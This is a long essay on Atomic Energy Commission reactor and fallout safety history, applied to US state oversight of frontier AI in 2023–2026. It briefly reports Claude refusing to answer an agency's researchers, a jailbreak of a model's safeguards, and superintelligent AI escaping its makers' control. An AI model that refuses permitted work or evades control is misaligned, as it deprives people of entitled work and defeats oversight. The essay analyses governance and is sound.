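Teller thought that engineers could not learn about reactors by trial and error, as they had with cars, because one error might endanger a city. His committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and install equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found a plausible accident that the designer had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. One engineer objected that safeguards should be based on experience rather than theory, and resigned after the first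 meeting. But there was very little experience with reactors. By 1951 the AEC required a written report on the hazards of every planned reactor.

By 1948 the committee also had a rule for the distance between a reactor and the public:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the radius in miles of the area that the operator must control, and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The committee assumed that half of the radioactive material would escape from a reactor with no containment building, and that a person at the edge of the area would receive 300 roentgens before getting away. A 10,000-kilowatt reactor needed a radius of one mile. A large modern power reactor, which produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need 17 miles. People could live beyond this distance, but the committee did not want a large town or an important industry close by.

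This rule would have kept large reactors far from the cities that needed their electricity, so designers looked for other protection. General Electric (GE) enclosed a reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell, and nearly all later American power reactors had some form of containment. The AEC gradually accepted containment in place of distance. In 1959 it proposed a minimum distance of a quarter of a mile for reactors of up to 100,000 kilowatts, for which the old formula would have given about 3.2 miles. Companies objected even to that, partly because they feared the figures would "become fixed in the public mind".

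Teller's committee could only advise, and the commissioners considered it their own job to weigh safety against the AEC's other aims. Some of Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention, but it blocked little at Hanford, where GE wanted to run the old reactors at higher power. In 1949 Teller complained that GE had supplied too few figures, and said that his committee could not "share the responsibility" for new plans without further consultation. According to Wellock, the committee said in 1950 that its fears would ease if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was only one in a million. GE had too little operating experience to show this, but the committee still approved an increase from 250 to 305 megawatts that year.

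In 1953 the AEC merged the committee with another into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. After the Windscale fire, the new committee managed to freeze Hanford's power levels in January 1958. GE argued that better instruments and procedures had made an accident less likely. The committee gave way in December, once the AEC was seriously considering systems to trap radioactive material inside the reactor buildings. The three wartime reactors were soon running at 1,350 megawatts, more than five times their design power.

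Still, the committees were a gain from state oversight. General Groves had relied on reviewers who worked for the project, but the committees' experts had no production quota, and they examined every new design and put their objections in writing. In 1955, the AEC's general counsel credited the committee with much of the agency's good reactor record. He was not neutral, but the practice of identifying the worst possible accident before construction was new to industry. The committee had no similar role in bomb tests.

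### Fallout in Nevada and the Pacific

The AEC began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951 because a site there was cheaper and more convenient than the Pacific islands. After the Trinity test, Stafford Warren had advised that any repeat be held at least 150 miles from people. St George, a town of about 5,000 in Utah, was roughly 135 miles east of the site, and some ranching families lived much closer.

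On 19 May 1953 fallout from a test called Harry drifted over St George. AEC monitors stopped cars to have them washed, and a radio announcement told people to stay indoors, but many were already outside. The AEC maintained that the levels were not dangerous. In 1955 it gave people near the test site a booklet in which it called them "active participants" in the nation's tests. In a 1957 edition it told them not to worry about reports of Geiger counters going crazy.

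The AEC paid much more attention to radiation from dust on the ground than to radioactivity in milk. In the early 1960s Harold Knapp, a scientist on its staff, calculated that infants in St George who drank local milk after the Harry test might have received 120 to 440 rads to the thyroid. That is 6 to 22 times the dose British officials tried to prevent when they banned milk after the Windscale fire. Some of Knapp's superiors resisted publication, but the AEC released a version of his work in 1963.

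The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the Nevada tests had released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, some 3,000 times as much as the Windscale fire. An Institute of Medicine panel later estimated that the iodine might cause between 11,000 and 212,000 thyroid cancers across the United States. The range is wide because nobody had measured what most people drank. Doctors can cure most thyroid cancers.

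Ranchers noticed the damage sooner. About 4,400 sheep and lambs died in the spring and summer of 1953, out of some 11,700 animals that had grazed near the test site. Some of the first veterinarians to examine them suspected radiation, but the AEC announced in January 1954 that radiation had not caused the deaths. The owners sued, and in 1956 federal judge Sherman Christensen found for the government, whose witnesses blamed malnutrition and disease. Congressional investigators later uncovered documents that the ranchers had not seen, and Knapp concluded that the sheep had swallowed enough fallout to kill them. In 1982 Christensen ruled that the government had deceived his court. An appeals court reversed his ruling the next year because it did not think the evidence amounted to fraud.

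People can still argue about what killed the sheep. The ranchers had no independent agency to ask. The AEC had exploded the bombs, collected most of the measurements, and investigated the deaths, and it then helped defend the government in court.

The worst exposure from an American test came in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, when the AEC and the military exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test named Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. The winds had become less favourable during the night, but the test's leaders went ahead. The Navy had moved the people of Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east, before the 1946 tests, but this time nobody had moved or warned them.

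White ash fell on Rongelap for hours, and children played in it. The Navy evacuated American weathermen from a nearby atoll the next day and the Rongelap islanders the day after that. The islanders had received about 190 rads, nearly half the dose that kills half the people exposed to it, and many suffered burns and lost hair. Most of the youngest children later developed thyroid disease. The ash also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its 23 crew died that September.

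On 11 March the AEC announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been exposed to some radioactivity during a "routine" test, and that there were no burns, although burns were beginning to appear by then. The AEC waited until February 1955 to tell the public that the fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have died without protection.

Presidents wanted the tests, so a separate safety agency would probably not have stopped them. But it might have had Rongelap evacuated in advance or told parents in Utah to use powdered milk, and neither step would have delayed the tests much. President Eisenhower recognised part of the problem in 1959, when he created a Federal Radiation Council to advise him on radiation limits, though the AEC's chairman sat on it. The United States stopped testing in the atmosphere before the 1963 treaty banned such tests.

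### The Fermi reactor

The AEC faced a different conflict when private companies asked to build reactors, because it had invited them to. In January 1956 a group led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison applied to build one at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The group later named it after Enrico Fermi.

The reactor was a fast breeder, a type that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. It had no moderator to slow the neutrons, and liquid sodium carried away the heat. In a water-cooled reactor, losing the water normally stops the chain reaction, because the water is also the moderator. In a fast reactor, melted fuel might run together into a more compact mass, which could speed up the reaction.

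The AEC had a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho, and part of its core melted during a test on 29 November 1955. The scientists knew this might happen and had taken precautions. But the operator misunderstood an order and lowered the control rods with a slow motor, so the chief scientist had to hit a faster control. The incident took about two seconds. Later analysis suggested that heat had bent the fuel rods in a way that strengthened the reaction.

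In March 1956 a physicist working for Cisler's group described three possible accidents to a subcommittee of the AEC's safety advisers. One would release as much energy as five tons of TNT. He had not yet calculated the other two. On 6 June the full committee wrote to the AEC that it knew too little to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It urged the AEC to expand its own research but doubted that enough results would arrive before the planned opening. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee, was more optimistic than most of his colleagues, but he wanted a prototype first. He warned that new technology always brought surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail".

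The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee on 28 June that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the safety committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee. The Joint Committee and the governor of Michigan then asked for the letter. The AEC refused the governor. It would send the letter to the Joint Committee only with a request to keep it confidential, which the Joint Committee would not accept. Harold Price, the head of licensing, had already given the company a copy in mid-June.

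The commissioners voted three to one for a permit on 1 August, with Murray against. Price told them that everyone agreed on what the safety problems were and differed only on how likely they were to be solved. Another commissioner, Harold Vance, admitted that the AEC would ordinarily issue a permit only once it was satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. The meeting is a clear example of how the AEC's dual mandate as builder and regulator affected a safety decision.

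The AEC could reasonably say in its defence that the permit allowed only construction, and that the company would have to solve the problems before it could run the reactor. If the company failed, it would lose its own money. But officials who have encouraged a company to spend millions of dollars may find it hard to refuse it an operating licence.

Three trade unions with many members in the area challenged the permit. They also had political reasons, since they wanted more publicly owned power and 1956 was an election year. An appeals court agreed with them in 1960. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two, holding that the AEC could delay its final safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor.

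The unions lost the case, but the dispute had already changed the law. In 1957 Congress required the AEC to hold public hearings and the safety committee to review every application for a power reactor. The committee still had no veto, but it now had to publish its reports, so the AEC could no longer keep them secret.

On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium in the reactor, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. Brooks had been right about trivial details. This one was a piece of a lining that the builders had added late as a safety measure, reportedly at the advisers' urging. The limited damage from this accident, which happened at low power, does not prove that a worse one was impossible or that the AEC was right to take the chance. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed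 for good in 1972.

### The accident study and its unpublished revision

Companies would not build large reactors without protection from the cost of a disaster. Groves had given Du Pont a secret indemnity, and Congress was now debating a public one. In July 1956 Senator Clinton Anderson asked the AEC how much damage a bad accident might do. Price and his deputy warned that on many points the available information would allow only "intelligent guesses". The AEC asked Brookhaven, one of its national laboratories, to estimate the damage.

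The AEC gave the resulting report, soon known by its document number, WASH-740, to Congress in March 1957. In its worst case, half of the reactor's radioactive material escaped without containment and the wind carried it towards a city. WASH-740 estimated that this would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The researchers thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but said that nobody knew how unlikely and that probably nobody ever would. Many of the experts they consulted refused to give a number, and those who did relied more on feeling than on calculation. The report also warned that years without an accident might make people complacent.

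Congress passed the indemnity, the Price-Anderson Act, in 1957. The government would pay up to $500 million beyond the $60 million that private insurers could offer, and the law capped total claims at the combined $560 million. The worst-case damage was more than twelve times that cap. The AEC had recommended unlimited cover, so in this case Congress gave the public less protection than the AEC had wanted.

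The AEC deserves credit for publishing a study that its opponents would quote for years. It behaved worse when the Joint Committee asked for an update in 1964. Reactors had grown, so they contained more radioactive material, and Brookhaven's new worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC hoped that a low probability would make this less alarming. Wellock describes two attempts to find one. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, could say from the few available records only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. If the true rate were that high, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect

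1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 major accidents a year

A second method, which relied partly on judgement, gave odds of between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The AEC's regulatory staff thought both results useless, and the AEC did not publish any of the update.

The AEC had some reason to be reluctant to publish its worst-case figure, because a worst case without a probability tells people very little about their risk. But it could have published the figure and explained honestly why it could not give a probability. It turned down requests from campaigners and a senator, and released the update in 1973 after a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue. By then the delay looked like evidence that the AEC had been hiding a danger.

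### The emergency cooling hearings

If a large pipe breaks and a reactor's cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to supply more before the remaining heat melts the fuel. For years the AEC treated the containment building as the last defence if emergency cooling failed. In 1966 experts realised that in the newest, largest reactors a melted core might also break through the building. The AEC decided to rely more on emergency cooling, and it moved research money from the study of melted cores to tests of the cooling systems.

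In small tests in Idaho around 1970, the emergency cooling water flowed out through the broken pipe instead of reaching the simulated core. The AEC at first kept the results quiet, hoping that more research would give a better answer. In June 1971 it issued interim rules. Groups fighting licences for individual plants challenged the rules with help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and in January 1972 the AEC opened a national hearing.

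The hearing lasted until the summer of 1973. Opponents could question the AEC's witnesses and demand documents, which exposed disagreements that had stayed inside the agency. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned before the interim rules came out that nobody understood the cooling systems well enough to base licences on them. Philip Rittenhouse, of the AEC's laboratory at Oak Ridge, named around thirty other specialists who had doubts. Many of them worked for the AEC or its contractors, and they distrusted the computer programs that companies used to predict how hot the fuel would get.

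The AEC issued stricter rules at the end of 1973. They lowered the permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 degrees Celsius), and some plants had to reduce power. Indian Point 1, an older reactor near New York, closed because modifying it would have been too difficult. Larger tests from 1978 found that emergency cooling worked better than the rules assumed. So the dissenters seem to have been right that the evidence was poor, although the systems were better than they feared.

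Like R101's inspector, Rosen and Colmar had no way to get past their superiors until outsiders gained the right to question them in public.

The AEC's best defence is that it paid for most of the science its critics used. It ran the breeder reactor that melted in Idaho, commissioned WASH-740, carried out the failed cooling tests, and employed many of the experts who testified against its rules. Private companies were often less realistic about accidents than the AEC. AEC staff estimated that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency about once in 1,000 attempts, while GE claimed less than once in 400 trillion. A consultant to the safety committee called the AEC's figure entirely reasonable and GE's entirely unreasonable. But GE had rightly warned in the 1960s that the AEC was neglecting small faults that could grow into serious accidents.

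The AEC's last large study supports this defence. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the probability of reactor accidents. His team drew "fault trees", diagrams of the failures that would have to happen before an accident, and combined the probabilities of those failures. The AEC wanted good publicity, and one commissioner, James Ramey, joked that he would oppose the study if it showed the loss of a single life.

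Rasmussen's draft of August 1974 predicted low death tolls, but it put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 17,000 per reactor each year. The AEC had been using one in 100 million for the most serious accidents. Rasmussen's figure was nearly 6,000 times higher, though the two are not quite comparable because many meltdowns would release little radioactivity. Rasmussen also found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the huge pipe break that the AEC had concentrated on. A small leak and human error both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

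### Private centrifuges

The AEC could also stop private work altogether. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas fast enough that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. This uses much less electricity than the method in the AEC's enrichment plants, which pushed the gas through barriers. A centrifuge plant can also be small, which makes it easier for another country to hide.

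The AEC tightened secrecy around centrifuges in 1960 but let a few American companies continue their work at their own expense under its security rules. In 1967 it told them to stop, saying that wider knowledge of the method could help other countries make bombs. This was a serious safety argument, but the AEC also owned every enrichment plant in the United States, so the companies it stopped might have become its competitors, and no outside body had to weigh the safety concern against the AEC's interest in avoiding competition.

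The ban probably did little to stop the technology from spreading. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges, and agreed in 1970 to build plants together. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch contractor, took designs from that programme to Pakistan, which used them to make material for bombs. The AEC began letting selected American companies back into the field in the early 1970s. The ban had delayed their work by several years, though it may have kept some details secret for longer.

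### The 1974 split and the plants it left out

The AEC tried to separate its promotional and regulatory roles before Congress did. It put regulation under its own director in 1961 and moved the regulators away from the promoters' offices in 1963, but the same commissioners still governed both. In 1971 a federal court severely criticised the AEC for neglecting environmental law, and the hearings on emergency reactor cooling damaged it further. The 1973 oil crisis gave another reason for change, because the government wanted one agency to research all kinds of energy.

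On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that abolished the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). On 19 January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over research and the weapons plants. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a White House memo to Ford, names Representative Chet Holifield as the bill's sponsor. Holifield had called for separate agencies 18 years earlier, in 1956, when the AEC approved the Fermi reactor.

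Congress exempted the weapons plants from NRC regulation, so the agency could not inspect Hanford's plutonium reactors or the factories that made bomb parts. The department that needed the plants' output still judged their safety. One reason for the exemption was secrecy, and officials also feared that an outside regulator might interrupt production. Parliament had made the same exemption for the British Atomic Energy Authority in 1959.

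The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 drew attention to Hanford's last plutonium reactor, which also used graphite and had no modern containment building. The Department of Energy shut it down in January 1987. Reports of leaks, old equipment and undisclosed accidents at other weapons plants followed. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose five members can investigate the plants and publish recommendations. The Secretary of Energy must respond to the recommendations but may reject them. The weapons plants still had no regulator with the power to close them, 41 years after the AEC set up Teller's committee.

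The NRC's independence has weakened since 2025. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules by November 2026, decide on new reactors within 18 months, and consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. He also ordered it to reduce the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. In June he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the President had given no cause. During a later lapse in government funding, the NRC suspended normal operations but continued essential safety work and the tasks in the May order.

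Supporters of the order argue that the NRC had become so slow that it kept out reactors safer than the power plants they would replace. That may be true, and faster decisions need not be careless. But another order issued the same day told the Department of Energy to approve some private test reactors itself, with the aim of starting three by 4 July 2026. Those reactors do not need an NRC licence, and the department that judges their safety also has the job of getting them built.

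## How the precedents bear on state control of AI, 2023–2026

By December 2026 no government had taken over a leading AI company. But since 2023 the United States has gained influence over these companies through reporting rules, contracts, a ban on one supplier and a voluntary accord. Most of these measures concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Companies train these models on vast amounts of data using thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

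### Reporting rules and the dispute with Anthropic

In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, that required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the threshold for models as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The order did not require companies to run particular tests or report particular capabilities. The government gained information, but the companies still decided what was safe to train and release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

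The next conflict began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed with the Defense Department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to be able to use it for all lawful purposes.

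In February 2026, according to press reports, the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Act lets the executive compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government could use it to monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban such training outside its own project. Lawyers disagree about whether it could do this without Congress or the courts. Even one forced contract would have come much closer to a transfer of control than the 2023 reporting rules did.

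The department used procurement law instead. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts. In August a federal court in California struck down one of the designations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found that designation an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

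On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The majority thought this fear was reasonable and did not require hostile intent by the company. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

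Anthropic kept final authority over its safety rules. The department could stop buying Claude, but it could not make the company change how it trained the model or what it allowed other customers to do. However, the department did gain a way to make refusal expensive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

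Part of this dispute was about use rather than safety, since a ban on mass surveillance limits what the state may do even with a model that works perfectly. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is partly a safety decision if the worry is that the model might select the wrong target.

Anthropic's case somewhat resembles the removal of Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, when the AEC's majority said his opinions had played no part. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court similarly found that the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's public advocacy and came from its refusal of a contract term. But Anthropic could take its case to two independent courts and win in one of them, while Oppenheimer's went to a board the AEC had appointed and then to the AEC itself.

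Du Pont got much better terms from the Army in 1942 because General Groves had no comparable company to turn to. The Defense Department could buy models from Anthropic's competitors, so it could more easily ignore one company's objection.

### The June order and the Fable 5 restriction

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave only selected companies and organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. In early June President Trump signed an order on frontier models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the result "state access without formal state control". Under the order, a company may give the government 30 days of access before releasing a model, so that officials can test it under classified conditions. The order created no licensing requirement and no power to refuse a release, so the companies kept the final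 decision. Some AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access whether or not a rule requires it.

The government soon went further, directing a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had made for the public. Officials believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards, but they gave Anthropic no evidence or specifics. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to the problem. Anthropic maintained that the flaw was limited and did not justify a broad restriction.

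For a time, the government had the final say over a safety decision. The details remain secret or disputed, so it may have been right. But The Cairo Review found no settled answer on who had authority to delay or restrict a model. Intelligence agencies, White House officials, Amazon and Anthropic seem to have improvised the process. Even an inventor under a patent secrecy order knows which official imposed it and can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

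In the same month, Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. Senior officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits, and the government already owned part of the chip maker Intel. Discussing stakes gave the government no new authority over the AI companies. A minority stake would not usually let the government set safety rules, but would give it a financial interest in fast sales.

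### The accord, the task force and Amodei's proposal

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee the people doing the checking. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to iDNES.cz, but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it created no legally binding rules. The companies kept final authority because they would choose the controls and hire the auditors.

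On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members, and says the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its task is both to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The AEC had a similar dual mandate, but it also had the legal power to refuse a licence. The announcement gave the task force no such power, so it did not transfer any authority over safety.

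The task force met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for monitoring its models, partly to stop them entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum standards for its internal controls, and would aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

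Deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice. But the White House statement included no penalty, and the companies still made the final decisions about their models.

Three days earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for compulsory rules. He had already argued in June that governments should be able to block a model with unacceptable risks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements:

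- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, including models they train or use only internally.
- Government agencies or testers they license would carry out compulsory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Companies would face a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model could help build its successors.
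- The pace of development would depend on progress in safety. The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the government indemnified Du Pont and GE, and Congress capped claims against reactor owners in 1957. Liability gives a company a reason to be more careful than inspectors require, but it does little good if an accident bankrupts the company or kills the people who might sue.

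A law along the lines of Amodei's essay would transfer the power to refuse a risk but leave companies to build the models, as Parliament did for commercial reactors in 1959. Amodei has a commercial interest in such a law, since it would also slow Anthropic's rivals. But Anthropic accepted some disadvantage in advance by delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also planned to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wanted in law.

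The threshold for blocking a model is likely to be contentious. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported in October on a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that would have let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Congress can at least debate such a threshold in public, whereas Arthur Compton decided for himself what risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable.

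### Nationalise, leave alone, or take control by degrees

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) proposes that the government use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying for them. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men, and sees seizure as a matter of sovereignty. His evidence includes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

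Ackerman makes little use of the nuclear history beyond calling the executives "con men cosplaying as Oppenheimers", and it gives his argument mixed support. He has a good case that private owners should not impose such a risk on everyone else. But the Defense Production Act would give that power to the President, and Ackerman wants the companies taken over by a government that has just punished one of them for limiting military use. The people living downwind of Hanford had no vote on the Green Run, even though the government owned the site.

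Adam Thierer rejects outright government ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because officials would have to decide which firms and technical solutions deserved support. He thinks markets discover what works by letting many firms try. His historical examples are mainly of government control of information and communications technologies, which he thinks harmed competition, innovation and free speech. He would address the risks of AI through broad taxes and generally applicable rules.

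The AEC's ban on private centrifuge work supports Thierer's fear that a state owner will exclude competitors. The history of reactor safety supports him less, because GE's estimates of the chance of an accident were far more optimistic than the AEC's, and competition did not correct them. Private control of AI cannot be assumed safe, since serious incidents happened under it in 2026.

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted, but did not recommend, a more gradual process that they called soft nationalisation. They expected the government to gain control through oversight, security rules, limits on customers and control of computing power, and to nationalise the companies only as a last resort. They thought a new Manhattan Project was unrealistic because AI already had more than a trillion dollars of private funding and tens of thousands of people working on it. By "soft"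 they meant mainly control without ownership, whereas Thierer uses the word for stakes and profit-sharing, which change who owns or profits from a company.

Their prediction has held up fairly well so far. The Cairo Review's account of 2026 is similar. It predicts that the state will move from gathering information to setting conditions on training and release, and then to integrating the companies into classified military work. According to the account, hard nationalisation would become a serious option only if those steps failed or a crisis occurred. The legal obstacles might then matter less than they do now. President Wilson used a wartime law to move the gas chemists, and Sir Stafford Cripps bought Short Brothers under an emergency regulation.

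### Safety features for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers the possibility that the United States will put the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks, into one government project. She takes no position on whether it should. She interviewed experts and proposed seven safety features, several of which address weaknesses in the wartime atomic project.

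Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with power from Congress to refuse a large training run or a new use of a model inside the project. Engineers would have to present a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the next step was safe, before and after the initial training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems. The board would need a supermajority to approve each step.

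She contrasts this board with the Interim Committee of 1945, whose four scientific advisers were not full members and could not bind it. She also wants her board to have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Energy Department may reject. The Interim Committee is a rather weak precedent for technical oversight, because its best-known decision was about using the bomb. Her comparison with the NRC is closer, since its commissioners make binding rules about technical safety. But the President would presumably appoint her board, and Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025 without giving him a reason. The board's legal authority would have little effect if members expected to lose their jobs for using it.

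Another proposal would help people in the position of Frank McWade, the R101 inspector whose superiors overruled him. The NRC lets an employee submit a technical disagreement to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and appeal the result. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a representative to keep the employee anonymous. She would also let junior technical staff stop a training run immediately, but require more senior approval to prolong the pause. Someone might use this power for sabotage, but a short halt is usually easy to reverse.

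She also wants the people who estimate risks to work separately from those who manage them. The AEC never fully separated these jobs, and its commissioners weighed warnings about reactors against their own plans to build more. One national project would still face foreign competitors, but she argues that it would have an advantage over several companies because it could set a single threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor would ignore it.

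### What a race does to the case for one project

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with light regulation of private companies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI could well cause human extinction, and they prefer an international halt to either option. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements:

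| Danger | US national project | Light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Criminals or careless users misuse it | Low | High |
| Great powers go to war | High | Medium |
| Harmful rule becomes permanent | High | Medium |

On these ratings, centralisation helps mainly with misuse, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. It does not reduce the risk of losing control, because the project would still be racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control. Similarly, secrecy and guards at the wartime atomic project kept plutonium from outsiders but did not prevent accidents by insiders, such as Harry Daghlian dropping a brick onto a plutonium core.

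*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligent AI are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that such AI, far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. If so, a rival that sees itself losing the race has good reason to start a war. A system powerful enough to defeat every other state might also escape its makers' control, or let the people in charge of it overthrow democracy at home.

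The argument depends on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In invented figures, let each of two countries get 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that holds back alone gets 0. If a country that races alone gets 5, racing is better whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone brings only 3, because the winner may lose control of its own system, each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then better when

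4p > 3p + (1 − p), or p > ½

Whether each side races depends on what it believes about the other. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence is a trust dilemma and that cooperation is achievable. Their argument is weaker if a government expects to keep control of its system, because that government may put the value of racing alone closer to 5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes up the argument and adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

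The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to this emphasis on beliefs. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who feared that Germany might be ahead, urged President Roosevelt to hand the project to the Army. The German Army had already decided to concentrate on other weapons. The Americans could not know this, and their fear was reasonable, but it led them to accept risks to beat a rival that was making little effort to build a bomb.

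The Baruch Plan's failure is less encouraging for cooperation. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reprints the summary of a study of the years 1944 to 1951. The study found that radical plans for international control can win broad support, but this support may be fragile and cynical.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, concluded that the answer was very unclear, but tentatively suggested that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate too much power. It recommended working on improvements that would help whether there was one project or several. The paper uses "Manhattan Project" mostly as a name for centralisation, and its argument is based on strategy rather than on the wartime safety record.

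Forethought's later piece, *AGI and World Government*, favours a project led by several democratic governments under an explicitly temporary arrangement if the first AGI project might grow into a world government. It does not claim that this settles the matter overall. The precedents suggest that it would be hard to keep such a project temporary or multinational. The Army's control of gas research was meant to end after the First World War but led to a permanent service. Britain contributed scientists to the atomic project, but Congress ended most of the cooperation in 1946.

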